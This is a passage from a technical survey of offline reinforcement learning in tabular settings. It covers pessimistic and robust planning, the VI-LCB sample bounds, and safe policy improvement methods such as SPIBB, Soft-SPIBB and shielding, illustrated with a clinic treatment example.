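V̂(s) ≤ r(s,π̂(s)) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,π̂(s)) V̂(s')

Applying the same inequality to V̂(s'), and so on, replaces more and more of the right-hand side with rewards that π̂ really earns. In the limit, V̂(s) ≤ V^π̂(s), so the promised value is never too high. A similar argument along the optimal policy's path, where each penalty can count twice, gives

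V*(s₀) − V^π̂(s₀) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × Σ_(s,a) d*(s,a) b(s,a)

Only the optimal policy's occupancy d* appears in this bound. A large penalty on a pair that the optimal policy never visits costs nothing.

### Planning for the worst plausible table

*Robust planning* starts from a set U(s,a) of plausible rows for each pair and values the pair by the worst of them:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ min_(p in U(s,a)) Σ_s' p(s') max_a' Q(s',a')

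Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed in 2005 that value iteration still works with this equation, as long as the choice of a worst row for one state-action pair doesn't restrict the choice for any other.

Suppose U(s,a) contains every row within an L1 distance η of the estimate. The worst of these rows moves up to η/2 of the probability from the best next states to the worst one, which lowers the average next-state value by at most η/2 times the range of values. So this method also in effect subtracts a penalty, but often a larger one. For a row with 100 next states and 10,000 records, η = 0.1 gives a penalty of up to 5% of the range, while the Hoeffding penalty at δ = 0.1 is about 1% before discounting. As in Lobo and colleagues' example, the L1 set also guards against errors that don't affect the average value.

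Uehara and Sun define their sets over whole tables instead of single rows. One set contains every table whose average log-likelihood per record is close enough to the maximum. Another contains every table whose rows are close to the maximum-likelihood rows, measured by the squared total variation distance averaged over the log (total variation is half the L1 distance). The planner then picks the policy with the highest value under that policy's own worst table. Rows with few records barely affect either average, so in the worst table they can be far from the maximum-likelihood rows, and rows with no records can be any distribution.

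We can apply the likelihood version to the running example by including all tables under which the log is at least a tenth as probable as it is under the maximum-likelihood table. The lowest success probability this allows is 0.1 for action 2 and about 0.493 for action 1.

| | True value | Plug-in value | Hoeffding bound, δ = 0.1 | Worst table in the likelihood set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 4.43 | 4.44 |
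| Action 1, poor routine | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.63 | 2.69 |
| Action 2 | 2.7 | 9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Action 3 | 0.45 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

An uncertainty set over whole transition tables limits the total misfit to the logged data, so the worst-case table can't have the worst possible values in many well-recorded rows at once. This makes the planner less cautious than one that treats each row separately. The plan is harder to compute, though, because the worst-case rows now depend on each other and the robust Bellman equation no longer applies.

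For tabular problems, Uehara and Sun prove that their planner comes within ε of any policy that the log covers, even one that depends on the whole history. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs on the order of C × S²A/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) records, where C is the concentrability coefficient of the comparison policy.

### VI-LCB step by step

Li and colleagues prove a much smaller requirement for *VI-LCB*, short for value iteration with lower confidence bounds. The algorithm starts from the maximum-likelihood table, with uniform placeholders in the empty rows. It then computes a penalty that depends on the current list of values V:

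b(s,a;V) = min{ max{ √(c L Var(V) / N(s,a)), 2cL / ((1 − γ)N(s,a)) }, 1/(1 − γ) } + 5/n

Here n is the total number of records, c is a constant, L is log(n/((1 − γ)δ)), and Var(V) is the variance of the next state's value under the estimated row.

The variance term replaces the range of values used in Hoeffding's bound. It is small when the likely next states have similar values. But a row with a single record always has an estimated variance of zero, so the variance term alone would give it no penalty. The term 2cL/((1 − γ)N(s,a)) prevents this because it is large when N(s,a) is small. It shrinks faster than the variance term as records accumulate. The cap of 1/(1 − γ) is the largest value any pair can have.

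Next, the algorithm starts with Q-values of zero and repeatedly applies a penalised Bellman update:

Q_new(s,a) = max{ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P̂(s'|s,a) V(s') − b(s,a;V), 0 }

where V(s') is the highest current Q-value in state s'. Empty rows always get a value of 0. The penalty changes with V at every pass, but Li and colleagues show that the values still converge as fast as in ordinary value iteration, provided γ is at least 1/2. Finally, the algorithm picks the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

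In the running example with δ = 0.1 and c = 0.05, the penalty for action 1 is 0.38, which gives a value of 5.02. Action 2 has zero estimated variance, but the other term brings its penalty to 9.27, so its value falls from 9 to 0. Action 3 also gets 0, so the planner chooses action 1.

The proof requires a much larger constant, c = 144. The penalty for action 1 then reaches the cap of 10, and all three actions have a value of 0. So the version of the algorithm covered by the proof doesn't prefer the best action, even with a hundred records of it.

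### How many records VI-LCB needs

A rough calculation shows where the sample size comes from. Put a penalty of about 1/((1 − γ)√N(s,a)) into the loss bound above. A pair has about nμ(s,a) records, which is at least n × d*(s,a)/C* by the definition of C*, the largest ratio between the optimal policy's occupancy and the log's frequencies. The weighted sum of penalties is then at most

√(C*/n) × Σ √d*(s,a) / (1 − γ)

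The optimal policy uses one action in each of the S states, so the sum of square roots is at most √S. The loss is therefore of order √(SC*/n)/(1 − γ)², so about SC*/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) records are enough to bring it below ε.

The variance-based penalty removes one more factor of 1/(1 − γ). A single transition can change the value by as much as 1/(1 − γ), but this can't happen at every step because the total reward is also at most 1/(1 − γ). The variance of the next state's value, averaged over the policy's path, is therefore of order 1/(1 − γ) rather than 1/(1 − γ)².

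The theorem of Li and colleagues guarantees a policy within ε of the optimum, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, once

n ≥ c₁ × SC*/((1 − γ)³ε²) × log(nS/((1 − γ)δ))

The upper bound for VI-LCB also holds with the clipped coefficient in place of C*, and there is a matching lower bound. If n is below a small constant times SC*_clipped/((1 − γ)³ε²), there are two Markov decision processes such that any method fails to reach accuracy ε in at least one of them with probability 1/8 or more. VI-LCB therefore has the best possible worst-case rate up to a logarithmic factor, and Steier treats the tabular model-based case as settled.

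The earlier version of VI-LCB in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* needed on the order of SC*/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) records. The improvement is a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99. The variance-based penalty accounts for one factor of 1/(1 − γ). The other comes from using the whole log in every pass, where the earlier version divided it into separate batches for different passes.

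Reusing records makes the proof harder, because the current values depend on the same records as the transition rows that multiply them. Li and colleagues address this by comparing the process with one in which a chosen state is absorbing. The values in the second process don't depend on the chosen state's records, and they are close enough to the original values for the bound to apply to those too.

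Logs made of trajectories need an extra step in the proof. For tasks of H steps, Li and colleagues split the trajectories into two halves and use the first to decide how many records to draw from the second. If a state has m visits at a given step in the first half, they draw at most

m − 10√(m log(HS/δ))

records for it, and none if this is negative. With 100 states, 10 steps and δ = 0.1, this version ignores every state that has fewer than about 920 visits at that step. The method has the right rate for large logs, but it would discard all the data in a small one.

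The required number of records can be smaller than the number of entries in the table. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the table has S²A = 10 million entries. With C* = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the expression SC*/((1 − γ)³ε²) is 2 million. Fewer records can be enough because, for each pair on the optimal path, the planner needs only the average value of the next state, not an accurate row, and for all other pairs it only has to avoid overestimating their value.

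These figures leave out the constants. The proof of the upper bound uses c = 144 and c₁ = 21,000 × 144, or about 3 million. For 100 states, a clipped coefficient of 2, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and a target of ε = 0.2, which is 2% of the largest possible value, the expression without constants is 5 million. With them, the theorem requires about 650 trillion records, while the lower bound only rules out success with fewer than about 200. Li and colleagues call their constants conservative. The theorem shows how the requirement grows with S, C*, γ and ε, but it is too loose for deciding whether a particular log is large enough.

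### Testing VI-LCB on a gambling problem

Li and colleagues also used a gambling game to test the version of VI-LCB for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The gambler has between 0 and 50 dollars and bets whole dollars on a coin that lands heads 45% of the time. The game ends when the gambler reaches 50 dollars, loses everything or has made 100 bets. They compared VI-LCB with ordinary value iteration on the same estimated table, averaging over ten trials at each log size.

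VI-LCB had the smaller loss at every sample-size setting tested, from 54 to 22,026, and the difference was largest for small datasets. At a setting of 50, it did better from every starting balance. On a logarithmic plot, its loss fell with a slope of −0.502 as the dataset grew, close to the −0.5 that the theory predicts.

The experiment used c = 0.05, although the theorem for this version requires at least 16. With c = 16, the penalty would exceed 1 even at the largest sample size, and the reward for a win is at most 1, so every estimated value would be zero. The good results therefore come from a version of the algorithm without a proven guarantee. The log contained records from every state-action pair at every step, so the experiment tests how the planner handles noisy rows, but not how it handles actions missing from the log.

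### Learning probability intervals

Suilen and colleagues tested robust planning with the probability intervals described earlier, one for each transition. Every interval starts at 0.0001 to 0.9999. If a pair has N records and k of them led to a given next state, the new lower end of that transition's interval is

(m × old lower end + k) / (m + N)

and the upper end follows the same formula. The weight m is 10 if the observed frequencies fit the old intervals and 5 if they don't.

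In the running example, the interval for the probability of a good end becomes 0.545 to 0.636 for action 1 and 0.167 to 1.000 for action 2, and stays at 0.0001 to 0.9999 for action 3. The lowest values of the three actions are 4.91, 1.50 and almost 0, respectively, so a robust planner chooses action 1. It also chooses action 1 in the poor-routine variant, where that action's lowest value is 3.27.

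However, these intervals aren't confidence intervals, because their width shrinks as 1/N while the sampling error shrinks only as 1/√N. For an action with a true success probability of 0.6, the lower end would be above that value in about 13% of logs with 100 records and in nearly half of logs with 10,000, so it isn't a reliable worst case. With 10,000 records the error is small, so the planner's choice may still be right.

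Suilen and colleagues also tried intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, which they intended to cover the whole table with a stated probability. The paper's formula divides each interval's width by the number of transitions, which narrows the intervals. A valid version would widen them by dividing the allowed error probability by that number instead.

They compared both kinds of interval with single posterior-mode estimates and with UCRL2, an exploration algorithm they adapted to produce robust policies. The six test problems were a chain of 30 states, a simplified aircraft-avoidance task, a slippery 10 × 10 grid, a choice between 99 actions, and two betting games, only one of which was favourable to the player. They ran each experiment 100 times.

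The linearly updating intervals produced an optimal policy first in every problem, although the Hoeffding intervals did about equally well on the chain and the grid. UCRL2 was the slowest. On the chain, all three interval methods chose wrong actions at some point because of poor estimates. The linearly updating and Hoeffding intervals recovered within about 100 trajectories, while UCRL2 needed more than 100,000.

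In the unfavourable betting game, only the planner with single estimates chose a poor policy, and it needed almost 10,000 trajectories to correct this. Caution happens to be optimal in that game, so the robust planners chose a good policy from the start. The planner with single estimates also often overestimated how well its policy would perform, while the interval methods usually underestimated it.

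In another test, Suilen and colleagues swapped the chain's transition probabilities partway through. Only the method with linearly updating intervals and a limit on the weight of old data found the new optimal policy.

All these results rely on newly collected data. The learner explored with an optimistic policy, which seeks out actions that might turn out well, and knew in advance which transitions were possible. The experiments support robust planning for getting reliable value estimates from incomplete data. They don't show how it performs on a fixed log, where no new data can correct a wrong interval.

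### If the best action is missing from the log

If action 3 really succeeded 95% of the time, it would be worth 8.55. But its lower bound would still be 0, even with a longer log from the same clinic, so the planner would choose action 1, which is worth 3.15 less.

The usual reply is that no other method could have known from this log how often action 3 succeeds. The log would be identical if action 3 succeeded 5% of the time, and a planner that chose it would then lose 4.95. Li and colleagues give a similar example, in which one of two first actions appears on average once in the whole log and has about a 37% chance of not appearing at all. The clipped coefficient is either close to 1 or equal to the number of trajectories, depending on which action is better, and no method can determine which is better from a log that lacks the action.

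This reply shows that the mistake is sometimes unavoidable, but not that pessimism is the best response, which depends on the planner's aim. If the choice is only between actions 1 and 3, and the value of action 1 is known, then action 1 guarantees 5.4 and action 3 guarantees nothing. Pessimism is therefore right if the aim is to maximise the guaranteed value.

Another option is to minimise the largest possible *regret*, the difference between the best available value and the value of the chosen action. Action 3 could be worth anything from 0 to 9. The largest regret is therefore 3.6 for choosing action 1 and 5.4 for choosing action 3, so action 1 is still better. In the poor-routine variant the two figures swap, so the untried action has the smaller worst-case regret. A patient would probably still prefer a treatment that works 40% of the time to one that nobody has tried, but this preference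 is a judgement about risk and doesn't follow from the logged data.

### Worst-case comparisons with other rules

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, make the regret objection general. They study bandit problems, which have a single decision with unknown average rewards, and consider rules that choose the action with the highest

(average observed reward) + α/√N(a)

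A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, α = 0 gives the plug-in choice, and a positive α favours actions with few records. For fixed counts, all these rules provably have worst-case regret of order 1/√N_min, up to logarithmic factors, as long as α isn't too large in either direction. Here N_min is the number of records for the least-tried action.

This result weakens the case for pessimism less than it seems to. The worst case is always a problem in which the least-tried action matters, and no rule does well on such a problem. In a log like the running example, where one action has a single record, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret, so it can't be used to distinguish a good rule from a bad one.

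The rules perform very differently on particular problems. Pessimism does well if at least one good action has many records, while optimism does well if all the bad actions do, because the planner can then rule them out and choose from the rest. In simulations with 100 actions, Xiao, Wu and colleagues found that pessimism was best when the log concentrated on the best or tenth-best action, and optimism was best when the log contained few records of the good actions and many of the others.

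They also prove that no single rule comes close to the best rule on every problem, where the best rule is chosen separately for each problem from those with near-optimal worst-case regret. The ratio of the two regrets grows without limit as the log grows. The proof uses two mirror-image problems with two actions each, where any rule that does very well on one must do badly on the other.

Even so, Xiao, Wu and colleagues give two reasons to prefer pessimism. The first is a comparison of regret bounds when the well-recorded actions are chosen at random. With ten actions, five of them well recorded, the pessimistic rule has a lower bound than the optimistic rule in at least 99.6% of cases. The optimistic rule has the lower bound only if the five well-recorded actions are the worst five. The second reason comes from simulations that measured actual regret. With two actions, each rule had lower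 regret half the time, and the pessimistic rule's share approached 100% as the number of actions grew.

They also judge each rule's regret relative to how hard it is to estimate the best action's value when we already know which action is best. By this standard, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the plug-in and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. The standard favours pessimism by design, since it allows high regret when the log contains little information about the best action. That is reasonable for a clinic that mostly uses good treatments, but not for one whose records are mainly failures.

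This paper is consistent with the theorem of Li and colleagues for the same reason. When C* is small, the log covers the optimal policy well, and pessimism has the best possible worst-case rate over such logs. Without that assumption, pessimism can lose its advantage, and *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* suggests the same for longer tasks.

### Good results with the wrong rewards

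Experiments can't easily settle the dispute, because benchmark logs mostly come from noisy versions of near-optimal policies, and such logs favor pessimism. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found a sign of this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained pessimistic methods on standard logs after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. Many of the resulting policies still performed well, and a few outperformed policies trained with the correct rewards.

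One of their examples is a tabular grid in which an agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recording stopped early whenever the agent touched the lava, while the agent could stay at the key forever. A planner with a penalty proportional to 1/√N(s,a) found the same successful policy with all three kinds of wrong reward, while a policy that imitated the log failed. The penalty made the planner avoid states where the data ran out, which in this log were near the lava.

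The running example shows a simple version of this effect. If every reward is negated and the planner doesn't raise negative values to zero, the Hoeffding bound is −6.37 for action 1, −18.66 for action 2, and lower still for action 3 if an empty row gets an unlimited penalty. The planner chooses action 1, the best treatment, even though the negated rewards favor harming the patient, because the clinic mostly used that treatment. If the clinic had mostly used the worst treatment, the planner would have chosen that instead.

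The larger experiments used neural networks and about 16,000 training runs to test five algorithms on 15 logs of simulated walking robots and 15 robot-arm tasks. The effect of wrong rewards depended on the data. For two of the robots, recording stopped when the robot fell, so longer recordings usually showed better behaviour. On these logs, the two algorithms with provable pessimism generally did well with wrong rewards. On more varied logs from the same robots, where there were many ways to stay within the data, wrong rewards generally led to worse policies than the true rewards.

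Li, Misra and colleagues therefore suggest also training every method with wrong rewards, to separate what it learns from the rewards from what it gains by staying close to the data. For a third robot, every recording had the same length, so avoiding the end of a recording gave no useful guidance. Methods trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better on this robot than simply imitating the log.

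## Copying the logging policy where data are thin

A clinic with a working routine may care less about finding the best policy than about avoiding a worse one. *Safe policy improvement* makes this the goal. Given a log and the logging policy π_b that produced it, the learner looks for a policy π that satisfies

Pr( V^π(s₀) ≥ V^π_b(s₀) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ζ is the loss the user accepts, and δ is the permitted chance of a larger loss. Because loss is measured relative to the logging policy, a policy that harms half of all patients counts as "safe" if the logging policy also harmed half.

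Plug-in planning provides this guarantee if every state-action pair has enough records, but real logs almost never meet that condition. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduces SPIBB, an algorithm that needs many records only for the pairs where its policy differs from the logging policy.

### The SPIBB algorithm

The user chooses a count threshold N∧, and the algorithm marks every pair with fewer records as thin. Starting from the logging policy, it then repeats two steps:

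1. Compute the Q-values of the current policy on the maximum-likelihood table.
2. In each state, copy π_b(a|s) for every thin action, and give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest Q-value.

The algorithm stops when the policy no longer changes. Laroche and colleagues prove that, under the maximum-likelihood transition table, this final policy is the best of all those that copy the logging policy's probabilities for state-action pairs with little data.

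The example for the second step is a state with four actions, two of them thin. The last column shows a variant that may take a thin action less often than the logging policy does, but never more often.

| Action | Estimated Q-value | Logging policy | Thin | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | yes | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | no | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |

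Action 4 looks best, but neither version raises its probability. The variant has no guarantee, although it did better than SPIBB in most of the experiments.

In the running example with a threshold of 10, the data for actions 2 and 3 are thin. SPIBB therefore keeps their logged probabilities of 1/101 and 0 and gives the remaining 100/101 to action 1, which reproduces the logging policy exactly. This policy's true value is 5.37, 0.03 below the best possible, while plug-in planning chooses action 2 and gets 2.7. In the poor-routine variant, SPIBB gets 3.59 out of a possible 3.6. The estimate of 9 for action 2 does not affect SPIBB's policy in either case.

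SPIBB's protection depends on the threshold N∧. With N∧ = 1, action 2 counts as well recorded and receives all the probability that the logging policy gave to actions 1 and 2, so SPIBB repeats the plug-in mistake. If action 2 had exactly ten records, the threshold of 10 would let SPIBB change its probability, but action 2 would look better than action 1 in only about 1% of logs.

### The guarantee and the count it demands

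With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value falls short of the logging policy's by at most

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N∧) × log(2SA × 2^S/δ)) − G

where V_max bounds the size of any value and G is the improvement that the maximum-likelihood table predicts. G is never negative, because the logging policy is one of the policies that SPIBB may choose. The square root bounds the L1 error of a row with N∧ records. As in the simulation lemma, this error turns into an error in value, once for the new policy and once for the logging policy.

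The thin rows may have much larger errors, but their counts don't appear in the formula. The proof combines each free choice with any thin actions that follow it into one long transition, which ends at the next free choice. Both policies take thin actions with the same probabilities, so the log contains samples of these long transitions. The theorem therefore requires trajectories collected with the logging policy.

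Halving the first term of ζ requires a threshold four times as high, which leaves fewer pairs where the policy can change. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) work out the consequences for Wet Chicken, a benchmark with only 25 states and 5 actions in which a boat should stay close to a waterfall without going over it. The logging policy is worth about 30 and the best policy 43, and they ask for a margin of 8 with γ = 0.95, V_max = 20 and δ = 0.05.

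They report that SPIBB would need 1,832,114 records of every pair it may change. That figure corresponds to δ = 0.95; with the stated δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2.07 million. In their performance tests on the same benchmark, the best threshold was 7. At that threshold, the first term of ζ is about 4,300, although no total reward can exceed 80. The thresholds in use are therefore based on experiments, and the theorem gives them no meaningful support.

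### Tests on a gridworld and on random tables

Laroche and colleagues first used a 5 × 5 grid with four moves. The agent goes in the intended direction 75% of the time and otherwise slips sideways or backwards. Reaching the far corner earns a reward of 1. The logging policy had a value of 0.4, and the best policy had a value of 0.6.

They repeated the experiment 100,000 times for each log size, each time drawing a new log, computing a policy with each method and calculating each policy's true value. They reported the mean over all runs and the mean over the worst 1% of runs, which shows how each method performs when the log is unlucky.

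Plug-in planning did better than the logging policy on average, but it stayed well below the optimum, and more data sometimes made it worse. In the worst 1% of runs it did very badly, even with large logs, because it chose rarely taken actions whose few recorded outcomes happened to be good, as with action 2.

Robust planning did even worse on average. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most records, and did not head for the goal. A method that subtracts κ/√N(s,a) from each reward had one of the two best averages at κ = 0.003, but its policies did not head for the goal at 0.004, and it behaved like plug-in planning at 0.002. Even at 0.003, its worst runs on small logs did worse than the logging policy. SPIBB's worst runs did at least as well as the logging policy, except with a low threshold and only ten trajectories. The variant had the other top average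 and was safer than SPIBB.

A second set of experiments used randomly generated tables with 50 states, 4 actions and 4 possible next states per state-action pair. The logging policy's quality ranged from 10% to 90% of the way between random choice and the optimum. At 90%, only SPIBB and its variant avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. At 10%, plug-in planning and the reward penalty did better on both measures, because almost any change to the logging policy was an improvement and SPIBB copied that bad policy until the log was large.

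Scholl and colleagues found a related pattern in 10,000 runs on random tables and on Wet Chicken. Methods that penalise uncertain values performed better on average, while methods that restrict the policy performed better in their worst runs when data were scarce.

### When nobody knows the logging policy

SPIBB needs the logging policy's probabilities, which a hospital can't look up for its doctors. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them by counting, as N(s,a)/N(s), where N(s) is the number of records that start in state s. In states without records they use equal probabilities. With n independent trajectories and rewards of size at most R_max, this adds

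(2R_max/(1 − γ)) × √((3SA + 4 log(1/δ'))/(2n))

to the margin and 2δ' to the probability of failure. For a problem with the running example's 3 states and 3 actions, δ' = 0.05 and 101 trajectories, the extra margin is 8.8, when the largest possible value is 10. Bringing it down to 1 takes about 7,800 trajectories. The bound is again much more pessimistic than the experiments, in which Simão and colleagues found that estimating the policy cost little performance.

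In the running example, the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities, so nothing changes. But if the clinic occasionally used action 3 and the log happened to contain no instances of it, its estimated probability would be 0 and the new policy would never take it.

### Soft-SPIBB and its corrected guarantee

A fixed threshold treats a pair with nine records like one with none. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget ε for changes in each state:

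Σ_a e(s,a) × |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

The error e(s,a) is proportional to 1/√N(s,a), so even a small change in the probability of a rarely recorded action uses up much of the allowed change from the logging policy. Soft-SPIBB chooses the policy with the highest estimated value within this limit. On randomly generated tabular problems with a strong logging policy, its fast approximate version beat SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1% of runs.

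If the budget is too large, the new policy can be worse than the logging policy. The running example shows this with e(s,a) = √(2 log(2SA/δ)/N(s,a)) and the settings that worked best for Scholl and colleagues on Wet Chicken, ε = 1 and δ = 1. The errors are 0.24 for action 1 and 2.40 for action 2, so the planner can move 1/2.64, or about 38%, of the probability from action 1 to action 2. This lowers the policy's true value to 4.35, about 1 below the logging policy's. Setting δ = 1 also makes the formal confidence level, 1 − δ, zero.

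Nadjahi and colleagues presented Soft-SPIBB as provably safe, but Scholl and colleagues showed that the proof fails. It assumes that uncertainty grows slowly from one step to the next, with the average error of the next state-action pair less than 1/γ times the error of the current one, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose a state has one action, which leads to n final states with equal probability. Each final state then gets about 1/n of the records, so its error is about √n times as large. Two final states are enough to break the assumption for any γ above 0.71. Scholl and colleagues also tested the assumption on random tables, and for γ above 0.6 they never found a case where it held for every pair. This removes the guarantee but does not contradict the good experimental results.

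They repaired the method by adding a second constraint. In every state, the new policy must do at least as well as the logging policy when each action's Q-value is estimated by the average total reward recorded after that action. If those totals are independent and never exceed G_max in absolute value, the loss is at most εG_max/(1 − γ) with probability 1 − δ. In the running example, setting this bound to 1 requires ε = 0.01, and with δ = 0.1 the planner can then move only about 0.3% of the probability to action 2.

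A budget that small also blocks good changes. On Wet Chicken with a guaranteed margin of 8, the repaired method's worst runs averaged 29.7 with 10,000 recorded steps and 32.1 with a million, compared with 29.5 for the logging policy. An error bound that accounts for the variance of the recorded totals raised the million-step average to 35.4.

### Getting more from the same records

The factor 2^S in SPIBB's guarantee makes the required count grow in proportion to the number of states. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, reduce this to logarithmic growth by rewriting each transition as a series of yes-or-no outcomes. The first is whether the next state is state 1, the second, if it is not, is whether it is state 2, and so on. Every row in the rewritten problem has only two outcomes, and log(8S²A²/δ) replaces log(2SA × 2^S/δ). The rewriting is used only in the proof,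 so the algorithm stays the same.

For 100 states, 4 actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and ζ = δ = 0.1, the required count falls from about 100 million records per state-action pair to 21 million. Taking the error bound from a Beta posterior under a uniform prior lowers it to about 16 million. Wienhöft and colleagues call such numbers infeasible. In their experiments, they started from an ordinary SPIBB threshold and computed the lower threshold that gives the same margin under the new bounds. On the 25-state grid, SPIBB then began to improve on the logging policy with about half as much data as it needed with the ordinary threshold.

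Parameter tying can reduce the data needed further. In *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) pool the counts of rows known to share their probabilities and compare the pooled counts with the threshold. They also remove actions whose best possible outcome is worse than what another action guarantees. In 1,024 runs per setting, with thresholds of 200 and 1,000, pooling cut the data needed by more than a factor of 100 on two of the benchmarks.

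Pooling also spreads mistakes, since an estimate that is off by chance now affects many rows. In three of the five environments, some runs performed worse than the logging policy, and the drops were larger with pooling. Engelen and colleagues point out that every drop was within the permitted margin. But in one of these environments, a taxi-routing task, that margin was about 2,895, so staying within it is weak evidence of safety. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 helped more.

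Most of this theory still concerns tables and fixed logs. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the idea to online learning with learned models of the environment. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) applies the copying rule to games with several players and states that performance cannot fall below the baseline. This claim is stronger than SPIBB's theorem, which allows a loss of up to ζ.

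### Faults that the new policy inherits

Copying the logging policy preserves its bad choices as well as its good ones. Suppose some patients arrive with a rare condition, and the clinic's doctors give half of them action 1 and half action 3, with the same success rates as before. The log has eight records of each action. Five patients recovered after action 1 and none after action 3. Plug-in planning and a planner that subtracts the Hoeffding penalty would both choose action 1. SPIBB with a threshold of 10 keeps the even split because both actions have fewer than 10 records. The split is worth 2.93, compared with 5.4 for always choosing action 1. The variant also keeps the split, because no action has enough records to be given more probability.

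Like a pessimistic planner, SPIBB also passes over any treatment that the logging policy never takes, however good it is.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address the first problem by correcting the logging policy before SPIBB copies it. The user specifies which states are unsafe, which are targets and which transitions are possible. The method uses the log to compute an interval for each transition probability. It then computes the highest chance of failure that these intervals allow for each action. A filter called a *shield* removes actions whose highest chance of failure exceeds a chosen limit and divides their probability equally among the rest.

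In the running example, suppose the bad end is unsafe and the limit on the chance of reaching it is 60%. With δ = 0.1, the interval for action 1's success probability is 0.45 to 0.75, so its chance of failure is at most 55% and the shield allows it. Actions 2 and 3 could fail almost every time, so the shield removes them and the policy always chooses action 1.

Galesloot and colleagues ran each of four benchmarks 1,000 times, with SPIBB thresholds of 3 or 7. Shielding generally improved average performance and performance in the worst 1% of runs, especially with small logs. In a maze with two moving ghosts and 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every log size.

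The formal guarantee is weakest on those same small logs. It assumes that every state has at least one action below the limit, but with few records the intervals are often so wide that no action is. In the poor-routine variant, for example, action 1 could fail up to 75% of the time, so it is over the limit too. When every action is over the limit, the method keeps the one closest to it and any others nearly as close, and the guaranteed level of safety no longer applies.

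## Distribution shifts that counting cannot reveal, with a case from intensive care

A new policy visits different state-action pairs from the logging policy, but this alone does not change the true transition rows, so the counts still estimate the right quantities. The greater dangers are that the recorded states omit something that guided the logged actions, or that the process changes after logging ends. In either case, a row with a million records can be wrong for the new policy, and its counts will look the same as those of a correct row.

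### A change only in the visited pairs

In the first situation, which statisticians call *covariate shift*, the inputs occur with new frequencies, but each input still leads to each outcome with the same probability. Here the inputs are state-action pairs and the outcomes are next states. A common remedy is *importance weighting*, which weights each record by the ratio of the pair's frequency under the new policy to its frequency in the log.

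In a full table, importance weighting changes nothing. The weight w(s,a) depends only on the pair, so every record in a row has the same weight and it cancels:

w(s,a) N(s,a,s') / [w(s,a) N(s,a)] = N(s,a,s') / N(s,a)

Weighting does change a smoothed table, usually for the worse. For a policy that always takes action 2 in the running example, that action's single record has a weight of 101. Laplace's rule then gives a success probability of (101 + 1)/(101 + 2), or 0.99, instead of 0.67, because it counts one patient's success as 101 successes.

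Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general result of this kind. If the model class contains the truth and the sample is large enough, no method improves on unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The excess log loss under the new frequencies is of order

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

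where Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely a record from the log, or from the new policy, determines the parameters. In a table, each row has S − 1 free parameters and its own block in both matrices. The two blocks differ only in the factors μ(s,a) and d(s,a), the pair's frequencies in the log and under the new policy, so the trace is

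(S − 1) × Σ d(s,a)/μ(s,a)

The same ratios appear in the concentrability coefficients. Rare rows remain hard to estimate no matter how the records are reweighted. The theorem also requires I_S to be invertible, which rules out empty rows.

### When rows share parameters

The argument changes if rows share parameters, as they do when a designer ties rows together or trains a neural network to predict the next state. There may then be no parameter setting that fits every row. Ge and colleagues show that unweighted maximum likelihood can then converge to the wrong answer, while the weighted version converges to the best fit for the new frequencies.

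Suppose a designer wrongly assumes that actions 1 and 2 have the same success probability. In a very long log with the same proportions, the shared estimate approaches 0.597 because almost all records come from action 1. Weighting the records for a policy that always takes action 2 moves the estimate to the correct value, 0.3. But with the actual log, the weighted estimate is 1 because it uses only one record. Ge and colleagues' guarantee for weighting applies only if the weights are bounded. When the model class contains the true model, their error bound for weighting is never better than their bound for the unweighted method.

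Maximum likelihood also ignores the values of the next states, which can be a problem when state-action pairs share parameters. Suppose two pairs are modelled with a single success probability q. The first has 100 records and a success rate of 0.9, and its success and failure states are worth 5.1 and 5.0. The second has ten records and a success rate of 0.2, and its success and failure states are worth 10 and 0. Maximum likelihood gives q = 92/110, or 0.84, and overestimates the second pair's average next-state value by 6.4. Minimising the squared errors in value over the same records gives q = 0.201, which nearly eliminates the second pair's error and leaves an error of only 0.07 for the first.

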